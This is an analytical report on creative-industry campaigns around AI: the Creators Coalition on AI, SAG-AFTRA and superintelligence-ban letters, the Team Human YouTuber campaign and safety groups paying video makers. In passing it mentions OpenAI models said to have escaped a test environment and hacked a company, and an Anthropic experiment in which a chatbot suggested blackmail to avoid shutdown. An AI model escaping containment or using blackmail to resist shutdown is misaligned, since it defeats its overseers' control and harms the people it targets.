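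Whether such wordings persuade anyone else is uncertain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence on public messages about AI and concluded that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and the team's own message tests also suggested this.

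Warnings of extinction can still change minds in a receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts none raised it and 20% lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, and the survey had no comparison group. It also can't show whether they acted on their concern afterwards.

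These findings are consistent, because changing someone's estimate of a risk is easier than getting them to campaign against it. They suggest that safety advocates would recruit more actors and illustrators by starting with threats to their work and likeness than by starting with extinction. SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047 began with deepfakes of its members and moved on to biological weapons. But people who join a campaign over their jobs will expect its bill to protect those jobs, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have done so.

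## The Creators Coalition on AI

The Creators Coalition on AI campaigns over creators' pay, jobs and likenesses. It brings together film-makers, actors, visual-effects artists and people from groups that want to reform the technology industry. Its two main spokesmen also worry about how AI will affect everyone else, but its four official priorities do not include catastrophic risk. Its most visible work in 2026 consisted of meetings and teaching.

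### An early launch

Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, began proposing the coalition to colleagues in mid-2025. The founders spent more than six months talking to Hollywood's unions, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. They launched earlier than planned because of Disney's deal with OpenAI, according to FutureParty's *Hollywood Talent Launches Creative Coalition On AI*.

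The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt introduced the coalition on December 16, 2025, five days after Disney and OpenAI announced their deal. In *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, a video published by his company HitRecord, he said creators faced a threat "not from generative AI as a technology" but from the unethical practices of many big AI companies. He hoped to use public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits, and eventually legislation against them.

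The coalition launched with 18 founders and more than 500 signatories, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI*. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* named Cate Blanchett, Paul McCartney and Guillermo del Toro among them, as well as Mark Ruffalo, who had campaigned for SB 1047. A month later, Gordon-Levitt said that many thousands had signed. Anyone can add their name on the website, so the list shows that many creators are uneasy about AI, but it doesn't show what they would do about it.

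### The founders from outside entertainment

Randima Fernando co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigned against addictive social media before it turned to AI. Dawn Nakagawa is president of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and three more founders come from its Studio B, according to McCarty, in *Who’s Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?*

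None of these organisations works mainly on catastrophic risk, although the Center for Humane Technology has warned about the race between AI companies. In Hollywood, the Berggruen Institute has been more interested in the design of creative tools. It worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a report with eight rules for AI in film. One rule is that tools should support exploration, and another is that they should encourage "randomness and glitchiness". Nakagawa said that AI could be a powerful tool for creative expression but must not replace it.

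Other founders have a business interest in AI. The actor Natasha Lyonne co-founded Asteria, a film company that works with models trained only on licensed material. In January 2026 Kwan and Gordon-Levitt answered questions about this and other criticisms in a recorded conversation, HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*. Kwan said Lyonne and a colleague started their company because they disliked how the large AI companies built their models. He admitted using only licensed material made the company's models slower and perhaps not as good.

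A company like Asteria would gain from a law requiring licences, because its larger competitors would lose the advantage of free data. The coalition's demand for consent therefore suits the business of at least one founder, Lyonne, though that doesn't make her insincere. Frontier safety rules would matter much less to her company. California's SB 53, for example, places its main duties on the largest developers.

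The coalition does not seem to have announced any donors. In January Kwan said that everyone at the coalition worked for free and that it was looking for money and an executive director. That month it joined an alliance to teach film-makers about AI, run by the Sundance Institute, which also runs the film festival. Satter, in *Centering the Artist*, described the alliance as part of a three-year programme with initial support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* put that support at $2 million and set a target of training more than 100,000 artists.

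The money went to Sundance, and there is no sign that the coalition received any. But it is helping with a programme that one of the largest AI developers funds, which could make campaigning against that developer awkward.

### Four priorities

**Transparency, consent and compensation.** Gordon-Levitt wants people to be able to set a price for the use of their work in AI and to forbid some uses, such as pornography or political material. He thinks YouTube could lead the way because it already shares advertising revenue with the people who post videos. It could trace which videos contributed to an AI product and pay their makers accordingly.

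Kwan saw a problem with paying copyright holders. Studios own most of his films, so the money might never reach the cinematographers, costume designers and lighting crews. Gordon-Levitt agreed, and said he and his colleagues had signed away their copyrights before anyone imagined this technology. He thought the solution would probably need new legislation.

**Jobs.** Kwan suggested a tax on automation to fund retraining and support for people changing careers. He thought AI companies should pay because they openly talk about replacing workers. Gordon-Levitt doubted that for-profit companies would ever pay voluntarily, so he wanted the government to require it.

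**Guardrails against misuse and deepfakes.** When Kwan explained this priority, he talked only about deepfakes and how a society or a business can function when nobody knows what is real. "Misuse" could in principle also include using a model to build a biological weapon.

Kwan compares imagination to a muscle and wants governments to look after creative health as they do physical fitness. He also wants people to decide that some uses of generative AI are not worth having, even if they are legal and cheap.

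None of the four covers catastrophic risk. The founders have not explained why, but they did explain why they left out the environment, which Gordon-Levitt says is among the things he cares about most. Kwan said the coalition had little time or money and should stick to subjects it knew, while other organisations were already working on AI's environmental effects. By the same reasoning, the coalition would leave catastrophic risk to safety groups. This is a sensible way to run a small volunteer organisation, and it doesn't stop the coalition from supporting those groups later. Kwan wants to work with other professions, including teachers and doctors, so that technology companies face pressure from many directions.

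### Whether to slow down

The coalition's launch statement, which PetaPixel quoted, contrasted people who want to bring in AI "fast" with people who want to do it "right". In January Kwan described the second group as people who want to "slow down and actually get this right". Gordon-Levitt objected, saying that he usually bristles at the idea of slowing down and that he thought society should go fast while steering towards good uses of AI.

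Kwan welcomed the disagreement and said the coalition existed to have such arguments. But safety advocates who want to slow the development of powerful models would struggle to get the coalition's support while its two main spokesmen disagree about this.

They also disagree about the international race to build AI. Kwan believes that companies and nations are in an arms race that pushes developers to release products as fast as possible. He hopes that people in many countries will press their leaders to coordinate. Six months later, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for something similar in their "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Gordon-Levitt thinks talk of an arms race is mostly an excuse to let businesses make money and concentrate power. He is more worried that four or five companies will control most of the economy.

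Kwan also thinks the future lies in small models built for particular tasks, because they use less energy than general-purpose ones. Some safety advocates also prefer specialised models, though their reason is that such models should be easier to control.

### Why the coalition does not want a ban

At its launch, the coalition said, "This is not a full rejection of AI." Some creators took this as an endorsement of the technology. Kwan replied that he had no use for about 99% of its applications, but that a complete ban on generative AI would not work. He argued that the models would still exist even if investors lost interest and AI companies' share prices collapsed, just as the internet survived the dot-com crash. He also expected a ban to drive use underground.

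He compared generative AI to McDonald's, which changed how a country eats without serving very good food. He argued that AI films don't have to be as good as *Oppenheimer* to put film crews out of work if they are free and good enough for most viewers.

Kwan's other reason was tactical. He wanted voice actors and animators in the rooms where executives make decisions, and he said anyone who asked for a ban would get "laughed out of the rooms." He is probably right about studio executives. But his argument is about tools already in wide use, and it is less persuasive against a halt to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Gordon-Levitt signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

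### How it differs from a union

Unlike a union, the coalition cannot negotiate a contract that binds employers or call a strike. It calls itself an "agnostic convening organisation", and wants to include studios, talent agencies, YouTubers and technology workers as well as the people unions represent. One of its first acts was to bring together leaders of the directors', writers' and actors' unions, IATSE, the Teamsters and the producers' group Producers United.

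Kwan thinks negotiating with studios solves important problems but does nothing about how technology companies release AI to the rest of the world. In principle the coalition is freer than a union to speak about catastrophic risk, since it has no dues-paying members to answer to. But it also has to keep the support of studios and AI entrepreneurs, and a demand for strict limits on AI development might drive some of them away. Its main rival as an umbrella group, the Human Artistry Campaign, has narrower aims and has concentrated on licensing and likeness.

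### *The AI Doc*

While setting up the coalition, Kwan was producing a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Another coalition founder, Ted Tremper, was also a producer of the film, according to Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's teaching site. Kwan described himself as "just a producer" and said he had spent three years studying AI.

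The film covers AI's possible threat to humanity's existence, which the coalition's priorities omit. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and tries to work out whether AI will bring that danger or a better life. The subtitle combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", which roughly describes Kwan's position. He told Gordon-Levitt that he believed in AI's benefits but would not be comfortable discussing them until people had agreed on basic rules of trust and consent.

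It is hard to judge how creators in general received the film. Gordon-Levitt called it great, but he was not a neutral viewer. Kwan and the directors later discussed it on a Sundance Collab panel with Valerie Veatch, who had made another documentary about AI for the same festival.

At least two of the coalition's founders therefore knew the arguments about extinction well and still helped to launch an organisation that does not mention it. They may have thought a film could raise the subject more easily than a coalition that needed studios and unions to agree. If so, Kwan already takes the danger seriously, and safety advocates would have to persuade him that the coalition could address it without breaking up.

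### Gordon-Levitt's campaign for AI laws

Gordon-Levitt was campaigning for AI laws before he joined the coalition. In 2024 he and Ruffalo criticised Newsom's veto of SB 1047, partly because they feared AI could cause a catastrophe. He also has a connection to the field through his wife, Tasha McCauley, who was on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though Altman soon returned.

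By December 2025 he was talking mostly about other harms. At a Fortune conference that month, he asked why AI companies should not "have to follow any laws". His main example was AI companions that reportedly behaved inappropriately with children, even though company ethicists had approved them. A spokesman for Meta, one of his targets, had answered earlier criticism by pointing out that McCauley had been on a rival company's board.

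Gordon-Levitt argued that a company that takes the "high road" risks losing to a competitor that doesn't, so only the law can hold all companies to the same standard. Safety advocates use the same argument for compulsory testing. It applies both to a company that makes its chatbot safer for children and to one that spends six months checking whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

Stephen Messer, an entrepreneur in the audience, said that privacy rules had ruined the American facial recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt replied that opponents of regulation often pick out bad laws to argue against all laws. He agreed that America should not fall behind, and wanted a "good middle ground". That position would be compatible with a law like SB 53, but probably not with a long pause in development.

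### The coalition's first year

At the start of 2026 the coalition had a four-stage plan: unite creators, build better systems for using AI, fight companies that refuse to use those systems, and work with other industries. It would fight with methods including lawsuits, public pressure and legislation, especially in California. But Kwan said in January that the coalition had not yet set its ethical standards and did not know how to create them.

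Its best-documented work since then has been educational. Gordon-Levitt and Janet Yang, a producer and former president of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, explained the coalition's plans for industry standards in Sundance Collab's *Making of a Movement Meet the Creators Coalition on AI Video*. In June, Tremper gave the first quarterly update, Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026), and a second followed in September. It is unclear whether the coalition has published any standards, endorsed a bill or supported a lawsuit. Without one of these, it is hard to tell whether it can turn its famous supporters into political influence.

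In August 2026 a separate group released its own framework, which distinguishes between different uses of AI in film. Its organisers, the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been holding secret meetings about AI with film-makers, studio executives and technologists since November 2023. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, reports that about 120 people attended the event that produced the framework, and that the group's participants included Mira Lane, a Google vice-president.

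One of its categories is "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed creative control over what the technology produces. Kwan complained in January that too many of Hollywood's conversations about AI were "happening in secret and behind closed doors". The secret group has now given the industry a common vocabulary, which is some of the work he wanted the coalition to do in the open. The group's framework is about who controls a film, so it does no more for AI safety than the coalition's priorities do.

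Kwan's greatest fear for the coalition is that copyright will be settled first. He expects executives to reach a deal with or without the coalition, because the dispute affects their profits. He fears people will then declare AI ethical and that the "energy and leverage and power will suddenly dissipate". To prevent this, he wants to address jobs, deepfakes and human creativity at the same time as copyright, though he admits this is too much for the coalition to take on.

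Safety advocates have the same fear about creators as allies. Kwan's approach could keep creators organised after a copyright deal, but around the coalition's other three priorities. Safety advocates who want the coalition's help would have to persuade it to add a priority such as outside testing of frontier models to a list that Kwan already considers too long.

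## Joint calls to limit superintelligence

The Creators Coalition on AI left catastrophic risk off its list of priorities, but some of the people behind it have separately endorsed safety advocates' most ambitious demand, a halt to superintelligence development. Joseph Gordon-Levitt has signed two open letters from the Future of Life Institute calling for a halt, and SAG-AFTRA signed the second as an organisation. In October 2026 a third campaign, Team Human, brought YouTube stars together to call for a global slowdown. Neither the letters nor the Team Human campaign would give creators any new right over copyrighted training data.

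### The Statement on Superintelligence

The first letter came out on October 22, 2025. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The 2025 call to ban superintelligence did not specify who would enforce the ban, how to measure a consensus, or how close to superintelligence a company could come before it had to stop. A legislature could not pass the text as it stands. But a short, general text is easy to sign, and people who agree on little else signed this one, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Prince Harry and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also signed, and Bloomberg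 led with them in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety thought no open letter on AI safety had drawn a broader group of signatories. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 names on the first day, and the total later passed 134,000.

Creative figures were a small part of the call for a prohibition. The headline of the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), mentioned artists, but the summary below it named only two, the actors Stephen Fry and Gordon-Levitt. Both signed as individuals and risked little by doing so.

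No government appears to have adopted the ban. On September 29, 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the accord consists of voluntary commitments on safety practices, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

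The second letter, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was published in March and is much longer. It has 33 clauses in five groups, on subjects that range from monopolies to children's emotional attachment to chatbots. The clause on superintelligence almost repeats the first letter but changes one verb. In 2025 the signatories wanted scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, and in 2026 that it *can* be. Taken literally, the new condition is weaker, because a company in a hurry might still develop it unsafely even if a safe way exists. The drafters may not have intended any difference.

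Several other clauses would restrict AI companies well before anyone built superintelligence. The signatories want off-switches on powerful systems, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before developers build them. They would ban designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Developers would be liable for inadequate safety controls, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties. On paper, SAG-AFTRA endorsed far stricter rules here than when it supported SB 1047.

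Creators get very little from the text. The preamble objects to a "race to replace" people, and lists "creators" first among those whom AI companies would replace. After that there is no clause on copyright, on permission or payment for training, or on digital replicas. Two clauses come close:

- *Labelling.* Companies would have to label AI content that people could reasonably mistake for human work.
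- *Personal data.* People could see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets.

An actor could argue that recordings of her voice and face are personal data, so the second clause might help SAG-AFTRA's members. It would not help a novelist, because a novel is not personal data in any ordinary sense. Even if the clause gave the actor a right over this data, developers might not be able to fully honour it after training a model on her recordings. The declaration also contains general promises that would appeal to any union, such as sharing AI's economic benefits broadly and requiring democratic support for major changes to work.

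SAG-AFTRA signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, the actors Frances Fisher and Alyson Stoner, and at least six members of the union's local or national boards also signed as individuals. Most of the six sit on the Los Angeles local's board, which suggests that somebody there was asking colleagues to sign. Support within the union appears to extend beyond one official at its head office.

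Few other creative organisations joined. The clearest example of one that did is the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, whose members are paid for their voices, which voice-cloning software imitates. The Writers Guild, the DGA, IATSE, the Authors Guild, the RIAA and the Human Artistry Campaign were not on the list of signatories in May 2026. Neither was the Creators Coalition on AI, although two of its founders, Gordon-Levitt and Dawn Nakagawa, signed. Other signatories include Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote the 2024 statement against unlicensed training, and Remmelt Ellen, who had asked safety donors to fund creators' lawsuits.

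The missing organisations did not necessarily object to a ban on superintelligence. The organisers may never have asked them, or they may have disliked one of the other 32 clauses. A union's lawyers would also need longer to approve five pages on AI policy than a single sentence. The AFL-CIO's technology institute did sign, and several of the missing unions belong to the AFL-CIO.

More than 40 organisations had signed the declaration when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it soon after its launch, and the list later grew to more than 200. It includes a travel agency and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence. A politician reading the list will look for the few organisations that represent many voters, such as SAG-AFTRA.

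The declaration has led to more organising. The campaign group Ekō began collecting signatures from the public. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Ekō, 2026) tells supporters that the declaration's organisers asked for help to make it "the largest public campaign on AI in history". The organisers plan to take the result to policymakers and company executives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. Its five programmes cover policy, "pro-human" AI systems, cooperation between middle-sized countries, campaign messages and markets. None is specifically about creative work.

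SAG-AFTRA does not seem to have lobbied for the superintelligence clause since signing it. In the month it signed, it welcomed the White House's AI framework, then spent the spring and summer on the NO FAKES Act. It did not join the June letter against the Great American AI Act or the July court brief defending California's training-data law, which two other signatories or their sister organisations led.

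### Team Human

The Center for AI Safety launched Team Human in early October 2026. The campaign's two-sentence statement warns that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it". Its signatories, "alongside a chorus of experts", call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, also supports the 2025 demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree.

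The website explains how a slowdown could work in more detail than the Statement on Superintelligence does. Governments would track and guard the specialised chips that frontier AI requires, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. They could then restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would have to slow down together, and an international agency would check that they did, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. By the launch, the heads of the leading AI companies had also called for a slowdown, so the campaign could present itself as helping the companies do what they said they wanted.

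The campaign advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. The engineer Mark Rober has 83.1 million, the science channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million, and Rebecca Zamolo and the gaming channel Preston have about 41 million combined. These four channels account for about half the total. The number of separate viewers is lower because many people subscribe to more than one channel, and subscribing to a creator does not imply agreement with the creator's views on superintelligence. But the audience includes many people who would not read an open letter from scientists.

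Three of the creators gave their reasons on the website. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company. Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment" and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Only the first reason is about losing control of AI, the subject of the statement all three signed. A slowdown might help the environment, since larger models take more energy to train and run. It might help less with misinformation, because existing models can already produce plenty of it.

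The website draws a similarly unsupported conclusion about artists. Its list of dangers includes artists who "have to compete with copies of themselves", alongside AI-designed pandemics and human extinction. Slowing the development of new models would not remove those copies, because the models that make them are already in use.

The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. It also asks signatories for their postal codes so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative. A member of Congress has more reason to pay attention to 2,000 constituents than to 134,000 signatories from unspecified places. It is unclear how many people had signed by early December, or whether the center had delivered the signatures by then.

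### The music initiative

On October 8, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that it had launched three initiatives in a week, including one to mobilise the music industry on AI safety. It is unclear which artists, labels or unions have joined.

Musicians could easily support the call to limit superintelligence, but it would not get them paid, and they already had a more urgent dispute over AI licensing. Two weeks later, The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reported on a new campaign by their union, the American Federation of Musicians, for "consent, credit and compensation" when record labels license recordings to AI companies. The union was about to resume contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on November 3.

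The center also has to decide whom it means by the music industry. The union and the major labels disagree over AI money, so recruiting label executives may put off musicians, and vice versa. The safest common ground would be a demand unrelated to how the industry divides its income, such as a slowdown of frontier AI.

### How video makers differ from copyright owners

Online video makers usually own the copyright in their videos, but few make a living by licensing them. They earn from advertising, sponsors and merchandise, which all depend on how many people watch the next video. A record label can withhold its catalogue from an AI company or sue the company, but a YouTuber whose catalogue no one needs has much less bargaining power.

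She also depends on a platform she does not control. Kotzer (2026) reports in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop* that in August 2026 YouTube mistook Kurzgesagt's work for low-quality AI content, and the channel had to remove a video about microscopic predators. *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (2026) describes how, by December, people were also using AI to make and upload videos in the channel's style. Copyright offers limited help against imitations of a style.

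Instagram also faces a wave of material from accounts that use AI to copy comedians, artists and other creators. Its head, Adam Mosseri, called this a "tricky problem", according to *Head of Instagram Says He Has No Idea How to Deal With* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Instagram, so Team Human's creators are asking governments to slow down companies that distribute their work and, in some cases, pay them. There is no sign that either platform has punished anyone for signing. YouTube's mistake about Kurzgesagt came two months before the campaign began. But a creator who went on to campaign hard against Google might reasonably worry about being punished, while an actor with a union contract would not need to.

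Many video makers also use AI, and their audiences can be stricter about this than they are. Hank Green, who makes science videos, apologised to his fans in the summer of 2026 for how much he used chatbots, though he does not generate his videos with them. Pearl (2026) reports in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that he called the habit "careless" and said his wife and brother thought it unhealthy.

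A global slowdown suits independent creators who use AI better than most of the creative industries' other demands. A video maker who uses AI to edit or translate could keep all her current tools, because the campaign targets stronger systems that companies have not yet built. A strict licensing law might make her current tools more expensive. An AI company also can't easily win her over by paying her record label or studio, because she has neither. It would have to sponsor her directly, as safety groups already do with some creators.

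### Paying for attention

Safety groups began paying video makers well before Team Human. ControlAI did so to reach more viewers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The nonprofit's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

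The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Mox, which proposed a paid three-month fellowship for twenty video makers, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the institute's monthly budget would buy about 12 million minutes, equivalent to 1.2 million people each watching a ten-minute video. That is cheap for advertising, but viewing time measures only whether people watched, and they may do nothing afterwards.

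Paid creators do not always share their sponsor's views. After the SciShow episode, Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposite view seriously and wanted his viewers to hear several perspectives. ControlAI had paid to reach his audience but could not count on his support.

An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required 60% of participants' posts during the programme to be about AI's effects on society. Posts about workplace automation counted, as well as posts about catastrophe. One participant, Janet Oganah, mostly makes videos about work for an audience that is about 70% women. She said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room", and that people elsewhere might feel AI's effects differently.

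She was criticizing the movement's narrowness, and she still took part. No prominent creator seems to have objected publicly to being recruited or paid by a safety group. Criticism of the movement's money comes more from people who distrust it. David Sacks, the former Trump official, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and a list of sponsored videos would help his case. There is no evidence that the Center for AI Safety paid anyone to sign Team Human, but the center would be wise to publish any payments before an opponent does.

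Popular video also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Although the detail was real, creators who already suspect that warnings of catastrophe are hype would remember a story like this.

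### What a signature is worth

Most voters already seem to agree with the signatories. A poll published with the declaration found that 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, and Team Human cites another with 68% support for a pause and a ban. A legislator who has seen these polls learns little from more signatures. She still doesn't know whether anyone will vote, donate or campaign against her over the issue.

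For most of the actors who signed, the signature is the only evidence to judge them by. Gordon-Levitt is an exception because he has campaigned for AI laws since 2024.

SAG-AFTRA could do much more than sign the declaration. It has lobbyists and can mobilise its members, as it did for the NO FAKES Act, but it did not visibly use either to support the declaration. I think its signature was sincere, since so many board members also signed individually, but the union plainly did not plan to spend money on superintelligence in 2026.

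Team Human's creators have their own audiences. If Mark Rober made a video asking viewers to call their senators about a particular bill, he would reach far more people than any creative union can. Appearing on a website is a much smaller commitment. The campaign was only two months old in early December, so it is too soon to know whether its signatories will use their channels this way.

Shortly before the November 2026 elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political funds favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund that opposes regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. There is no sign that creative unions or the celebrities on these lists supplied much of the safety funds' money.

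None of the three statements names a bill, so a politician can praise them all without voting for any legislation. SAG-AFTRA went further in September 2024, when it asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 by a fixed date. That bill was far milder than a ban on superintelligence, but Newsom had to decide whether to sign it.
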